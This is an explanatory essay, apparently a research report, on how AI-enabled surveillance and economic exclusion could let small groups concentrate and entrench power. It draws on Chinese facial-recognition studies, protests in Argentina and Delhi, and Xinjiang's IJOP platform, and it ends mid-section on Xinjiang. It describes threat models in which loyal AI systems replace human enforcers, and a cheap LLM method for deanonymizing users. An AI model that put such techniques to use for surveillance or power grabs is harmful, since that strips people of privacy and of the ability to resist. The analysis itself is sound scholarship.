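# Concentration of Power through AI-Enabled Surveillance and Economic Coercion: Mechanisms and Evidence

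## How watching people and cutting them off can concentrate power

Power becomes concentrated when control over important decisions shifts to fewer people, who become harder to check or remove. Those people may be a party leadership, an army unit, a president's inner circle or a company's executives. A ruling group entrenches itself when it makes its own removal less likely. Concentration and entrenchment often occur together, but not always. A prime minister with a huge majority may gain a lot of power and lose it all at the next election. A weak government that has jailed its rivals may last for decades while deciding very little.

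*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. Under their definition, concentration is extreme when AI allows one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A government can become much harder to remove without coming near that threshold.

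Rulers make unwilling people obey in two main ways. Coercion by violence means killing, beating or imprisoning people, or threatening to. Coercion by exclusion means cutting people off from money, work, travel, communication or public services, or threatening to. Exile and employers' blacklists are old forms of exclusion, but exclusion used to work only if a great many shopkeepers, landlords and employers cooperated. Much of daily life now runs through a few chokepoints, meaning services so widely needed that whoever controls one, such as a national payment network, can exclude people from much of ordinary life. Over the same years, AI has made it easier to find out who people are and what they have been saying. Together these changes might let a small group hold power with the cooperation of fewer people.

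### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs other people to read letters, decide which writers are dangerous and arrest them. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, shows how many people this once took. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) put the country's population at 16 million, so roughly one person in 57 worked for the Stasi in some capacity. Even so, citizens occupied its offices in Erfurt on 4 December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters six weeks later. Knowing who its opponents were seems to have been of little use to the state once it was no longer prepared to use force on crowds of them.

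A ruler who needs other people to carry out orders can be stopped if they refuse. Protests over electricity and water shortages began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025. On 11 October soldiers joined the crowds in the capital after announcing that they would refuse any order to shoot demonstrators (AFP, *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway*, 2025). Their unit, CAPSAT, told other units to refuse as well (DW, *Madagascar*, 2025). President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. On 14 October parliament impeached him, and a CAPSAT colonel announced on the radio that the army had taken power. The same unit had played a pivotal part in the 2009 coup that brought Rajoelina to office (Taha, *Madagascar protests*, 2025). The colonel's first acts included suspending the Senate and the electoral body, so a refusal can end a government without spreading power more widely.

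There is also statistical evidence, but it is weaker than its headline numbers suggest. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, large-scale defection by the security forces (soldiers or police who stop carrying out orders) more than quadrupled the chance of success. Among nonviolent campaigns alone, the multiplier was about 46.

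The factor of 46 applies to the odds of success against failure, so the probability of success rises by a smaller factor. For example, a 20% chance of success would rise to about 92%. The estimate also comes from only 94 campaigns, and the data include each one only once, in its peak year, so they don't show the order of events. Soldiers may abandon a government because it is already falling. Stephan and Chenoweth state that their design cannot establish cause.

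*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the evidence on defection as limited and mixed. It distinguishes between kinds of disloyalty and finds that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more common during violent campaigns. Shirking is as relevant here as mutiny because it is how most reluctant officials resist. They work slowly, lose files or call in sick. When software does these officials' work, a ruler's opponents no longer benefit from this kind of resistance.

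### Identifying, choosing, punishing

To punish people for their politics, a state has to identify them, choose whom to punish, and then carry out the punishment. Identifying people means putting a name to a face, a voice or an anonymous account. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the general claim that state surveillance is older than AI, and that AI sharply cuts the money and labour needed to do it at scale. The claim about money and labour holds much better for identifying and choosing people than for punishing them.

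AI has changed surveillance most by making people easier to identify. Facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to faces in a database, can name strangers in a crowd, which officers would otherwise have to do by comparing photographs. Language models can now do something similar with writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their real LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users were easy targets because they had not hidden their identities. On a harder test, with partly redacted interviews of scientists, the agent identified 9 of 33, and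 the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. They note that any skilled investigator would notice the clues the agent uses. But the agent makes it affordable to identify people who were previously not worth an investigator's time.

Often none of this is necessary, because ordinary databases already hold the names of people who registered a phone with an identity card, paid for a train ticket by bank card or signed a petition.

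Choosing whom to punish depends partly on interpreting information about people. The Argument, a magazine, uses the writer Hitzig's distinction between surveillance, which tracks what people do, and spying, which interprets what they mean by it. States have long collected more information than their staff could interpret, and AI can do that interpretation. Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) points to systems that answer officials' plain-language questions about video footage. An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in March 2026 estimated that running all of America's 100 million CCTV cameras through an AI model would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units of data a model processes) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. The essay expects that cost to fall tenfold annually. The arithmetic is right,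 but the estimate leaves out the work of gaining access to millions of separately owned cameras, and the expected price fall is an extrapolation.

Here, too, a simple database query is often enough to identify people, such as everyone who donated to a particular fund or everyone who ignored a draft summons. AI is useful when the criterion is vague, like sympathy for a movement. But it is also least reliable in these cases, because predicting who will become an opponent is much harder than recognising a face. This difficulty is relevant to Xinjiang's police data platform.

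AI adds least to punishment. Arrests still require officers, and banks could freeze accounts long before machine learning. AI could, however, make punishment faster and extend it to more small offences. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes a hypothetical system, similar to speed cameras, that would combine facial recognition, digital tracking and large databases to fine people immediately for breaking any rule. The essay warns of a chilling effect on people who have not yet broken any rule.

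### When people stay at home

A simple rule shows why a small improvement in identification might matter a great deal. Let *b* be what a person gains by joining a protest, in whatever units suit, including the satisfaction of having stood up. Let *p* be the chance of punishment and *c* its cost in the same units. The person joins if

*b* > *p* × *c*

Suppose a person gains *b* = 5 from protesting and loses *c* = 100 if caught. If the state catches 2% of protesters, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than 5, so the person protests. If it catches 10%, the expected loss is 10 and the person stays home, even though the punishment is the same. The tipping point is *b*/*c*, or 5%.

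Limited police capacity usually keeps each protester's risk of punishment low. If the police can arrest 10,000 people, each person runs a 10% risk in a crowd of 100,000 and a 2% risk in a crowd of 500,000. A state that can identify everyone afterwards from video and phone data, and punish them by altering records, does not have this limit, so a bigger crowd no longer protects its members.

The rule also implies that a punishment can be milder if it is more certain. To deter someone with *b* = 5, the punishment must be greater than 250 at a 2% risk, but only greater than 10 at a 50% risk. A government that goes from finding 2% of its protesters to reliably finding half can therefore use a penalty one twenty-fifth as severe, and a travel ban or a blocked bank card may be enough where it once needed prison.

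Deterrence weakens when people who stay at home are also punished, through error or collective reprisal. If this happens with probability *q*, staying at home carries an expected penalty of *q* × *c*, and the condition for joining becomes *b* > (*p* − *q*) × *c*. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 6%, the right-hand side falls to 4, and our protester now joins. When a regime punishes almost at random, *q* is close to *p* and people have little reason to stay at home.

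The rule leaves out a lot. People act on the risk they perceive, so a camera connected to nothing may deter them as well as a working one. Anger at a crackdown can also raise *b*, as can seeing neighbours protest. The best evidence on whether AI surveillance has reduced protest comes from Chinese cities.

### Violence and exclusion compared

Blocking people's bank accounts can take far less labour than arresting them, as a rough calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose one arrest occupies four officers for three hours, including transport and paperwork. Arresting 10,000 people then takes 120,000 officer-hours, or 1,000 officers working eight-hour days for fifteen days, not counting the work of finding cells and guards. Now suppose a ministry already has the names of 10,000 people and wants to flag them in a database so that banks will block their accounts. Writing and testing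 the query might take 20 hours, and a clerk spending one minute checking each record would add 167 hours. The total of 187 hours is under five weeks' work for one person and about 640 times less than the arrests. Without the checks, flagging would take 6,000 times less labour than the arrests, but more people would have their accounts blocked by mistake.

The estimate understates the labor needed to exclude people because it leaves out the thousands who built and run the banking system. But that work was done for other reasons, and the state can use the system with little extra effort.

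| | Coercion by violence | Coercion by exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed | Many officers and guards, face to face with the victim | Few at the moment of punishment, working at a distance |
| Visibility | High: wounds, witnesses, film | Low: a declined card can pass for a fault |
| Precision | Poor against a crowd, better against a known individual | Exact about the record, but a wrong match hits the wrong person |
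| Reversibility | None for death, little for injury | An official can restore access quickly, though lost jobs and unpaid debts remain |
| Legal form | Criminal charges, emergency powers or open illegality | Often an administrative order, or a company's terms of service |
| Dependence on banks, telecoms and platforms | Low | High |

Visible violence can backfire on the government that uses it. On 12 November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded it. Stephan and Chenoweth treat the massacre as the turning point of an independence movement that won its own state in 2002. Blocking 200 people's payment cards would be harder to film. It is less clear how often violence backfires, though. When Stephan and Chenoweth analysed nonviolent and violent campaigns separately, a violent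 crackdown had no statistically significant effect on the outcome of either kind.

Exclusion is useful for bargaining because it can be reversed. Most excluded people have some way to regain access, such as a court ruling, a payment or a pledge of obedience. A blocked account does a little more harm each week, and the official who blocked it can offer to restore it, whereas a beating is over once it has happened and may leave the victim with nothing further to lose. If an independent court can restore access, people can at least challenge their exclusion. If they can regain access only by pledging obedience, those who do so give the state the submission it wanted.

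A ruler who controls people by cutting them off from services needs fewer soldiers but depends on banks, telephone companies and platforms, whose managers can refuse, sue or leak. The power to block the ruler's orders therefore moves from many people to a few, who seldom use it. A bank employee who blocks an account does not have to hurt anyone in person and may not know the reason for the block. Companies also tend to refuse more people than the law requires in order to avoid penalties, so a vague threat from the state can exclude more people than a precise order would.

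Cutting people off has limits that violence lacks. It does little to someone who lives on cash, borrows a relative's phone or has already left the country. It also depends on violence, because someone must stop the banned driver who drives anyway. Cutting people off probably reduces the number of arrests most rulers need, but they still need people willing to make them.

### How far it could go

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and last updated in December 2025, argues that AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Large projects have needed many workers, who had to be persuaded to some extent to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems can do such work, a small group can proceed without persuading them. Hadshar describes three routes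 to political power, which may reinforce one another: seizing existing institutions with AI workforces, perhaps through an automated military; growing so rich that institutions no longer constrain the group; and interfering with other people's ability to understand events and organise.

Such power could also last. If machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force because people have no labour to withhold. AI systems could go on applying a ruler's values after the ruler dies, and a single world power would have no foreign rival to bring it down. Stead and Hobbs similarly argue that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could take over those roles.

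The 80,000 Hours argument is mainly about automated labour, and surveillance has only a small part in it. The argument applies to surveillance because watching and punishing people are forms of labour, and some of that labour has already become cheap. Stead and Hobbs explicitly list mass surveillance, targeted repression and automated enforcement among the ways AI could disempower a majority.

Hadshar calls several of the economic routes to concentrated power quite speculative, describes interference with public understanding as the least studied part of the topic, and reports that the experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most. In a survey she cites, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116.

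She also names forces that work against concentration of power. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, or the feedback from AI improving AI may be weak, so that no developer gets far ahead. Models have kept improving quickly since she wrote, which makes the first possibility less reassuring. Competition could keep good systems in many hands. Voters, courts, the media and most of today's powerful people stand to lose from extreme concentration and will fight it if they can see it coming. A would-be ruler may also hesitate to rely on AI that might not obey.

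*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes that last doubt further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because they depend on loyalty and sacrifice, which an autonomous agent can only simulate. Such an agent could break the law or work against the regime, and borders would not contain it. This is a serious problem for a dictator who hands an army to AI agents, but a much smaller one for police who use software to match faces or a ministry that sends banks a list of people to cut off, since neither tool has to be loyal. The objection is therefore stronger against the extreme forecast than against the ordinary use of AI to watch people.

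The broadest recent evidence on how likely specialists think this is comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks. "Power centralization" scored 3.47 for severity on a scale of 1 to 5, fourth of the 24 and just behind three risks tied at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 11% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When asked for their three greatest worries, 23.5% of the experts included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

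These numbers are probably too high. Panellists rated severity only for risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk also probably worry about it more than most. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something intangible on the scale of a global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both answered 18% may have had different events in mind. The panel's definition of the risk covered the concentration of power and resources in groups with access to powerful AI, and the inequality that follows. It did not mention surveillance or coercion, and no figure in the study measures the danger from those alone.

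## Facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

Chinese police forces buy facial recognition through government contracts, and the Ministry of Finance keeps a database of such contracts. Researchers can use it to see which cities bought the software, when they bought it, and whether people there protested less afterwards. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) did this in *AI-tocracy*, with data that end in 2020. They concluded that unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, that these purchases reduce later unrest, and that the contracts make the supplying firms more innovative. Their evidence is strong for the first finding but weaker for the second, which matters more for whether a ruling group can entrench itself.

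### Counting unrest and contracts

The unrest figures come from GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. Between 2014 and 2020 it recorded 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China, including protests, public demands (such as for aid or a change of leaders) and threats (such as to boycott). Going by the study's averages, about a quarter of the episodes were protests and nearly half were threats, so much of the "unrest" was verbal.

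To track purchases, Beraja and colleagues matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 against a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition. They found 28,023 contracts between 1,095 of these firms and police departments, border control and other public-security bodies. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. A contract shows that the police ordered a system, but not whether they used it well or at all.

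The economists then followed 344 prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter. They express most results in standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Unrest varies so much between prefectures that one standard deviation is about 18 episodes a quarter, while the average is 2.4. Those 18 extra episodes went with roughly 0.7 of an extra contract, against an average of 1.7.

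The timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest. Their purchases of facial recognition software were only slightly higher before an outbreak, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. They also bought more high-resolution cameras at the same time, which they would hardly need if they were buying the software for show.

### Why the economists needed the weather

Comparing cities that have a lot of facial recognition software with cities that have little wouldn't show whether it works, because police buy it where there is unrest. The best-equipped cities would tend to have the most unrest even if the software reduced it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how much unrest a city has but doesn't depend on what its police have bought.

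Protests in different Chinese cities often break out on the same days, and local conditions affect whether people also protest in a particular city. The economists used LASSO, a statistical procedure that selects useful predictors from a long list. The list included 18 weather measures, their combinations, and a marker for whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. The procedure was used to predict how much unrest the conditions favoured in each prefecture and quarter.

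They first used this prediction to check the link between unrest and police purchases. Weather-driven unrest also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The procedure splits the data at random, though, and the size of the estimate depends somewhat on the split. When the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was smaller but still positive, at 0.24.

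Then they used the prediction to test whether facial recognition dampens unrest. If it does, the same protest-friendly weather should produce less unrest in a city whose police already own a lot of it. Leaving out the controls, the equation is

unrest = *a* × AI + *w* × weather + *d* × (weather × AI)

where "AI" is the stock of public-security contracts up to the previous quarter and every quantity is in standard deviations from its average. The coefficient *w* is the effect of the weather in a prefecture with an average stock, and *d* is how much that effect changes when the stock is one standard deviation larger. In the baseline version *w* is 0.9176 and *d* is −0.2265. So one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.918 in an average prefecture and by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691 in a better-equipped one. The reduction is 0.2265 / 0.9176, or about 25%.

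When Beraja and colleagues replaced the AI stock with a combined measure of AI and cameras, the effect was larger. Their coefficients imply a 62% reduction in the weather's influence (0.5688 / 0.9113), though they describe the reduction as half. The table shows the reduction under each set of controls and its significance level, which is roughly the chance of seeing an effect this large if there were no real effect.

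| Controls | Cut from AI | Significance level | Cut from AI with cameras | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local income | 25% | 10% | 62% | 5% |
| Population | 29% | 5% | 70% | 1% |
| Government revenue | 25% | 10% | 63% | 5% |
| All three | 28% | 5% | 68% | 1% |

Cameras alone had no such effect. One would expect this if the gain comes from identifying people, since police can do little with footage they cannot search.

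### Fewer patrols, more software

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs. Of the study's results, this is the most relevant to whether AI lets a government rule with the cooperation of fewer people, because these departments were recruiting fewer patrol officers, who might refuse to break up a crowd.

Besides the police, Chinese cities rely on neighbourhood grid workers, who visit households, settle disputes and report trouble. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes a ten-point monthly scorecard for these workers, on which they lose two to five points for failing to stop a complaint from turning into collective action. Guo found that having more grid workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not.

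Digital tools can also make grid workers more obedient. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, used 51,611 procurement contracts to study Chinese cities that track their grid workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that adopted this monitoring had fewer protests afterward, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). This suggests that a government can curb shirking by monitoring its officials, without replacing them.

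In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues credit facial recognition software with a drop in unrest, but some of that drop could come from better supervision of grid workers. They count contracts with "smart city" offices as public-security purchases, and city governments that favor facial recognition may well also favor tracking their grid workers.

The firms that supplied the police gained as well. Within two years of a first police contract signed after local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. To check whether any government contract would have helped as much, Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that had won non-police contracts in places with similar unrest. The police suppliers still produced about ten more products. Adjusting for the size of the firm and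 the contract reduces the gap to four products, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues reply that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, because a contract helps a firm partly through money. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether police contracts also help firms in other ways.

If they are right, unrest pays for better tools of control, which then become available to other police forces.

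### How much weight the finding can bear

The baseline estimate of the effect on unrest is −0.2265, with a standard error of 0.1153, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The data are compatible with anything from almost no dampening to a cut of nearly half. Two of the four versions of the estimate are significant at the 5% level, and the versions with cameras have stronger statistical support, so the pattern is probably not pure chance, but the figure of "one quarter" is a rough central guess.

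The result also concerns surges in unrest rather than its average level. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and with all the controls the figure is 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. For AI and cameras together, better-equipped prefectures have more unrest in average weather, and have less only once the weather is about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual. These average-weather figures do not measure the technology's effect, because police buy it where they expect unrest. The paper therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much unrest facial recognition prevents overall. Dizikes (2023) notes in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the economists acknowledge they cannot estimate the direct effect.

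The weather is close to random, but the distribution of AI across places is not. Places with a lot of AI may be better governed or have more ambitious officials. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies did not significantly dampen unrest, and neither did past unrest or the career prospects of local leaders. Allowing for past police hiring left the estimated effect of police AI almost unchanged. These checks help, but the estimate for non-police AI also points towards dampening, and its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the police estimate.

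Relying on news reports is another weakness. If the prefectures that buy the most facial recognition are also the best at keeping protests out of the news, GDELT would record fewer surges there even with just as many people protesting, and the software would appear to have worked. The economists answer that Chinese censors have mostly tolerated news of local unrest, which lets Beijing learn what its local officials are hiding. They also found similar levels of unrest in data from Radio Free Asia, and similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. I would expect censors to be stricter about some of these than others, so the similar effects support the economists' answer, but this test would not detect an official who suppresses all three.

 

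The August 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* independently supports the central claim with different data. It uses 136,330 protests with known locations, while *AI-tocracy* uses fewer than ten thousand episodes coded from news reports. The newer paper measures camera density with software that searched 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest, but camera density alone had no reliable link to a city's total. Cameras did seem to move protests around, with fewer within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots and perhaps slightly more 200 to 400 metres away. Two teams using different protest data have now found that facial recognition matters and that cameras alone do not, although the city-level link in the newer paper is a correlation, with no outside factor such as weather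 to separate cause from effect.

The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they stand, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. If so, the effect comes more from what police do to a few people than from fear among the wider public.

The effect may have changed since 2020. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found that surveillance makes Chinese citizens more compliant with everyday rules, but that this increase in compliance fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk. But *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese edition of a *Journal of Democracy* article, reports that language models are taking over work that officers in Chinese police command centres used to do, such as directing units based on incoming data. Neither change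 appears in the data behind *AI-tocracy*.

Beraja and colleagues say they do not take their results to mean that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, though they add "yet" in brackets.

### Fewer protests without less anger

Even if facial recognition reduces protest, people may be no happier with their government. In the deterrence rule, better identification raises the risk of punishment but doesn't change people's reasons for protesting. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for hiding one's real views because showing them is risky. For example, people may praise a policy they hate or stay away from a march they support.

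A small increase in caution can sharply reduce protest without changing anyone's opinion. In a hypothetical example, ten residents are equally angry about a land seizure but differ in courage. One will protest alone, another will join if one person is already out, another if two are, and so on up to the last, who needs nine, so all ten protest. If a new camera makes the second resident wait for two others instead of one, nobody is willing to be the second to join. The first resident then protests alone, and attendance falls from ten to one.

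When people will protest only if enough others do, one person losing her nerve can prevent a revolt. If she regains it, others may follow, and a town that looked content can suddenly be in revolt. This is one reason why outsiders and the government can learn so little from a long period of quiet. In November 2022, after years of heavy government spending on surveillance, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest covid lockdowns.

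As part of their case against AI-assisted repression, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the appearance of an all-seeing state frightens people into feigning loyalty, which rulers then mistake for real loyalty. When the system visibly fails, the fear can quickly turn to anger. They accept that AI is good at identifying people the police already know, but criticize attempts to predict who will become a threat. Their argument is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, because a government could have fewer protests each year and still face a growing risk of a large one. It is hard to say how much that risk grows, because people hide the grievances that would reveal it.

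Xu (2020) points out that dictators lack detailed knowledge of each citizen's hostility to the regime, and so cannot tell whom to repress and whom to buy off. Surveillance can supply some of that knowledge, but people who know they are being watched censor themselves. According to a summary of unpublished work by E. Yang, quoted by a reader on the blog Programmable Mutter, China's AI surveillance predicts political trouble poorly without data from other sources, because self-censorship distorts the data the software learns from.

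Opinion polls have the same problem. Guo reports that China was among the countries with the highest support for government surveillance in the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. Guo thinks much of this support is sincere, and found in an experiment that a message about cameras helping to care for children and the elderly raised it by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. But respondents who were hiding their opinions would also move towards the answer that an official message seems to favour. About 46% of Guo's respondents said they had no interest in petitions or protests, which could reflect indifference, caution or both.

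### Argentina and Delhi

Governments outside China are buying similar tools. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. Police in Argentina and India have used facial recognition during periods of large protests. Journalists and campaigners in both countries can openly ask protesters about it, which is much harder in China.

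Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 residents of Buenos Aires, including journalists, pensioners, students and activists, conducted between October and December 2025. Argentina's government had bought a licence for Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, along with drones and software for monitoring social media. It had also adopted a protocol allowing federal forces to break up protests without a warrant and record who took part. Some interviewees said they now protested less or chose their protests more carefully, and some linked this directly to fear of being identified or of later repression. Others had moderated what they wrote online.

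The interviews show that this fear exists and how people adjust to it, but not how common it is. Amnesty International looked for people connected with the protests near the National Congress, and four of the 21 interviewees belonged to its own youth group, so they probably worry about surveillance more than most residents do. The sample may also have missed people who were too afraid to get involved in the first place. The interviews also can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the police, since someone who stays at home may be more afraid of being hit than of being recognised. Some people keep protesting anyway. Common Dreams reported that Ana Tapia, who protests against pension cuts, told Amnesty, "We’ve all been fully identified for a long time now."

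In Delhi, protesters went ahead in much larger numbers. In the summer of 2026, students gathered at Jantar Mantar, the city's usual protest site, over irregularities in the national entrance exam for medical colleges. Their leaders called themselves the Cockroach Janata Party (CJP). Outlook India's *CJP Protest Under AI Watch* reported that police parked a van beside them with software that compared faces in the crowd with a police database, and that some students hid their faces for fear that a police record would keep them from getting a government job. A petition to the Delhi High Court alleged that officers had threatened to send photographs to students' parents and colleges, and that this had deterred people from coming. Srivastava (2026), in *Ensuring law and order, not snooping*, reported that the police denied any intrusive surveillance.

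The surveillance did not stop the protest. Students marched on Parliament without permission and, according to the police account in Saxena (2026), *Delhi Police Denies Mass Facial Recognition At Jantar Mantar Protests*, broke through several layers of barricades. Sinha (2026) wrote in *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* that the movement was becoming national by 23 July. The authorities had also cut off mobile internet around the protest sites, and students switched to messaging apps that pass texts from phone to phone by Bluetooth.

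One protest that went ahead does not disprove an average across hundreds of Chinese prefectures, where unrest also continued. But the contrast suggests that whether facial recognition deters people may depend on whether it can identify them and whether courts can protect them. The Delhi police told the Supreme Court that their system recognises only people who already have criminal records, according to *‘Only criminals’* (2026) in The Indian Express. If that is true, the software was unlikely to name a student without a record, though she may still have feared it would. Sinha doubts the claim, citing earlier investigations that found a database category of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", with pictures from previous demonstrations. Students could also ask a court to intervene, and the Supreme Court later quashed the police cases arising from the protests.

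It made an exception for 2,873 people whom the software had matched to criminal records at Jantar Mantar between 20 and 26 July. Reporters for The Indian Express' *At least 25 murder, rape accused whom Delhi Police software caught* checked 205 of them, all accused of murder, attempted murder or sexual crimes. At least 25, or 12%, had been in jail when the software placed them at the protest. The 12% is a minimum error rate for this group, because a wrong match is easy to prove only if the person was locked up, and some of the other 180 may have been at home. The rate can't be applied to the remaining 2,668 people, who faced less serious charges and were less likely to be in prison. The police say that a match is only a first step and that officers will verify each one before acting.

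False matches weaken deterrence and burden the people matched, who must hope that the matches are verified carefully. India's Supreme Court has agreed to examine whether the police may use facial recognition on protesters at all, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026). Meanwhile, the police still have the footage. An officer told reporters there is no fixed limit on how long they keep it, because an investigation might begin months later. Sinha expects any lasting harm to demonstrators to come then.

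## Xinjiang's police data platform and mass detention

In Xinjiang, in China's far west, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) pools data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Officials checked the names they received, and in the one week for which figures have leaked, they detained two thirds of the people on the list. Delhi's police say they will use a similar check, with an officer reviewing each match before anyone acts on it.

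About 13 million Uyghurs and members of other Turkic, mostly Muslim peoples live in Xinjiang. In 2009 Uyghur rioters in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014 and escalated it after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the authorities then held an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps.

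### From a meter reading to a camp

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officials used to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. The resulting study, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes a version of the app from November 2017. The researchers had no password, so they could examine the app's forms and code but not the central computer.

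The idea of merging databases predated the platform. Three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government told Kang (2025, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*) that officials blamed the 2009 riots on the police's failure to identify dangerous Uyghurs, and ordered a central database combining records from banks, railways and phone companies. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to predict terrorism from data on everyday behaviour.

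By 2017 the platform was taking in data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up. Gates at some checkpoints secretly collected the identifying numbers of passing phones. Officials entered other details through an app, which prompted them to record a person's height, blood type, car, bank account and political affiliation, linked to a national identity number. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 cadres (staff of government offices, state companies and public institutions) to visit households regularly, and from October 2016 they made officials stay in Muslim families' homes.

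The platform then flagged departures from what it treated as normal, such as using too much electricity, driving a car registered to someone else, staying abroad "too long", leaving the home district without permission or having a phone that went "off-grid". The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and prompted officers to investigate the relatives of people who had merely obtained a new phone number.

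Each flag became a task on an officer's phone. If the flag concerned electricity use, the officer received the meter reading and the dates, questioned the resident, and chose an explanation from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the platform could send officers instructions to collect information from someone, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. It also logged officers' locations when they filed information and scored officials on how well they completed tasks.

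Officials, not software, decided whom to detain. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 camp detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials had then evaluated. Police and other administrative officials seem to have made these decisions without the approval of a prosecutor or court, which China's constitution requires for every arrest. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and when Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. The list gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about one person in ten, but it contained no allegation that any of them had committed or planned violence. Roughly four in five of that group were detained because of something a relative had done.

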